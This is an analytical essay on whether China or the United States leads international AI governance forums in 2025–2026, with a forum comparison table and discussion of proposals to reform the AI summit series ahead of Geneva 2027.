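CSIS warned in 2025 that the American refusal reinforced a leadership vacuum "that China appears ready to fill". Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI exactly where it was contrasted even with Xi's position. Washington is clearly isolated in these forums, but the evidence so far that China leads them is fairly weak.

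| Forum | Participation | Powers or output | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly report without recommendations | Voted against | Voted for |
| Global Dialogue | Nearly 170 countries in Geneva | Discussion | Absent in 2025, sent an adviser in 2026 | Supports it |
| Security Council session, September 2026 | 15 members | A briefing, with no common rules | Opposed new structures | Called for cooperation |
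| REAIM, A Coruña | 35 of 85 governments endorsed | Voluntary principles | Declined | Declined |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Cooperation, no clear commitments | Outside | Founder |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Non-binding declaration, supply-chain projects | Founder | Outside |

China has not drawn more countries than the United States, which has been building its own groups while rejecting universal ones. At the second Pax Silica summit, in June 2026, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement that treats AI as an opportunity for growth. That was five more than had joined China or signed with it in Shanghai three weeks later. Jacob Helberg of the State Department used the summit to reject a global governance framework. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he instead offered partners "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to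 contribute to new breakthroughs without rebuilding every part of the supply chain at home.

Signatures are a crude measure, since countries can join both sides' groups and some do so mainly to keep their options open. According to Brookings specialists, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. That concern is a sign of American influence, but not of enthusiasm for American policy.

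The United States lost the vote on the panel heavily. China was on the winning side, along with Britain, the EU, South Korea and most of the developing world, but it did not direct the result. Spain and Costa Rica negotiated the resolution, El Salvador and Estonia chair the Dialogue, and a Canadian and a Filipino chair the panel.

China's influence on the agenda is stronger. It has asked for capacity-building at every stage, and governments ranked that first in the Dialogue's consultation. But poorer countries have wanted the same thing for their own reasons, so China may be following them as much as leading. Chinese institutions have also begun to propose technical projects. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. If many countries adopted those methods while the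 United States stayed away, China would gain lasting influence over how AI models are evaluated.

Neither country has put much public money into its group. Washington announced three Pax Silica grants in July, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, so they total at most $150 million. The first is for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama. Specialists at Brookings thought the sum too small for the initiative's ambitions. Tanner and colleagues mention no budget for WAICO. China's free models are probably worth more to their users than either organisation is, but China could release them whatever Washington did at the UN.

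Beijing looks least like a leader in its actual decisions. Like the United States, China stayed out of the Finnish-Norwegian call for compulsory testing. It also declined to sign the principles in A Coruña. Both were good opportunities for China to lead the world towards rules for frontier AI, if it wanted to, and its signature would have been more impressive because the United States was absent.

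American refusal may even make Beijing's position easier. Chinese diplomats can call for global governance knowing that Washington will block any binding agreement, so they never have to say whether they would accept inspectors in Chinese data centres. The United States could test them by supporting one narrow commitment at the UN, such as Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons. China would then have to either accept a promise that suited both countries or weaken its claim to leadership by refusing.

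CSIS could still be right in the long run, because international institutions change slowly and officials who attend every meeting learn how to shape the next text. For now, France, Finland, Norway, Canada and Britain have taken over much of the role that Washington gave up. They have ideas about safety but none of the leading models, so their proposals depend on American and Chinese companies for information and on the American and Chinese governments for enforcement. CSIS made a similar point about the Dialogue in 2025, that governance means little without the country that leads in the technology.

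### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and there is already a host for 2028. The summits have become much larger since Bletchley Park and focus less on frontier safety. Geneva will also compete with the UN Dialogue, which meets in New York in May, and with the G20, which Britain plans to use for the same subject.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), published by the Oxford Martin School in July 2026, contains proposals by 14 specialists, including Bengio, for repairing the series. It accepts that the Paris and New Delhi summits attracted more countries, but notes that each host still sets its own agenda and that the series relies on informal rules and an improvised secretariat. A promise made at one summit can therefore be dropped at the next. In New Delhi, for example, promises about usage data replaced the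 safety commitments that companies had made in Seoul.

Velasco and colleagues want four changes:

- two tracks of participation, so that large public events do not crowd out work on frontier AI
- a more durable secretariat
- agendas that successive hosts coordinate
- technical meetings alongside the summits

A permanent secretariat would be the most useful of these if its staff kept a public record of who had promised what and whether they had done it. It is also the change most likely to alarm Washington. Kratsios complains about bureaucracy and centralised control, and he could see permanent staff as the start of an international agency. The hosts might reduce that risk by limiting the office to keeping records and organising meetings.

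Technical meetings should be easier for the Americans to accept. CAISI already tests models with Britain's AI Security Institute, and Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China. Specialists could compare methods in Geneva without asking any government to endorse global governance.

The two tracks raise the older problem of which discussions should include China. Britain and South Korea kept it out of their leaders' discussions, and it did not join the wider texts on testing. If the Swiss repeat that arrangement, the smaller group might work faster and leak less, but it would exclude the country with the strongest open-weight models. If they invite China into the smaller group, they will need to limit discussion to subjects that are safe to share, such as incident reporting and general testing procedures. The American government has less reason to object to including China on those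 terms than it had in 2025, since it now discusses the same subjects with Beijing.
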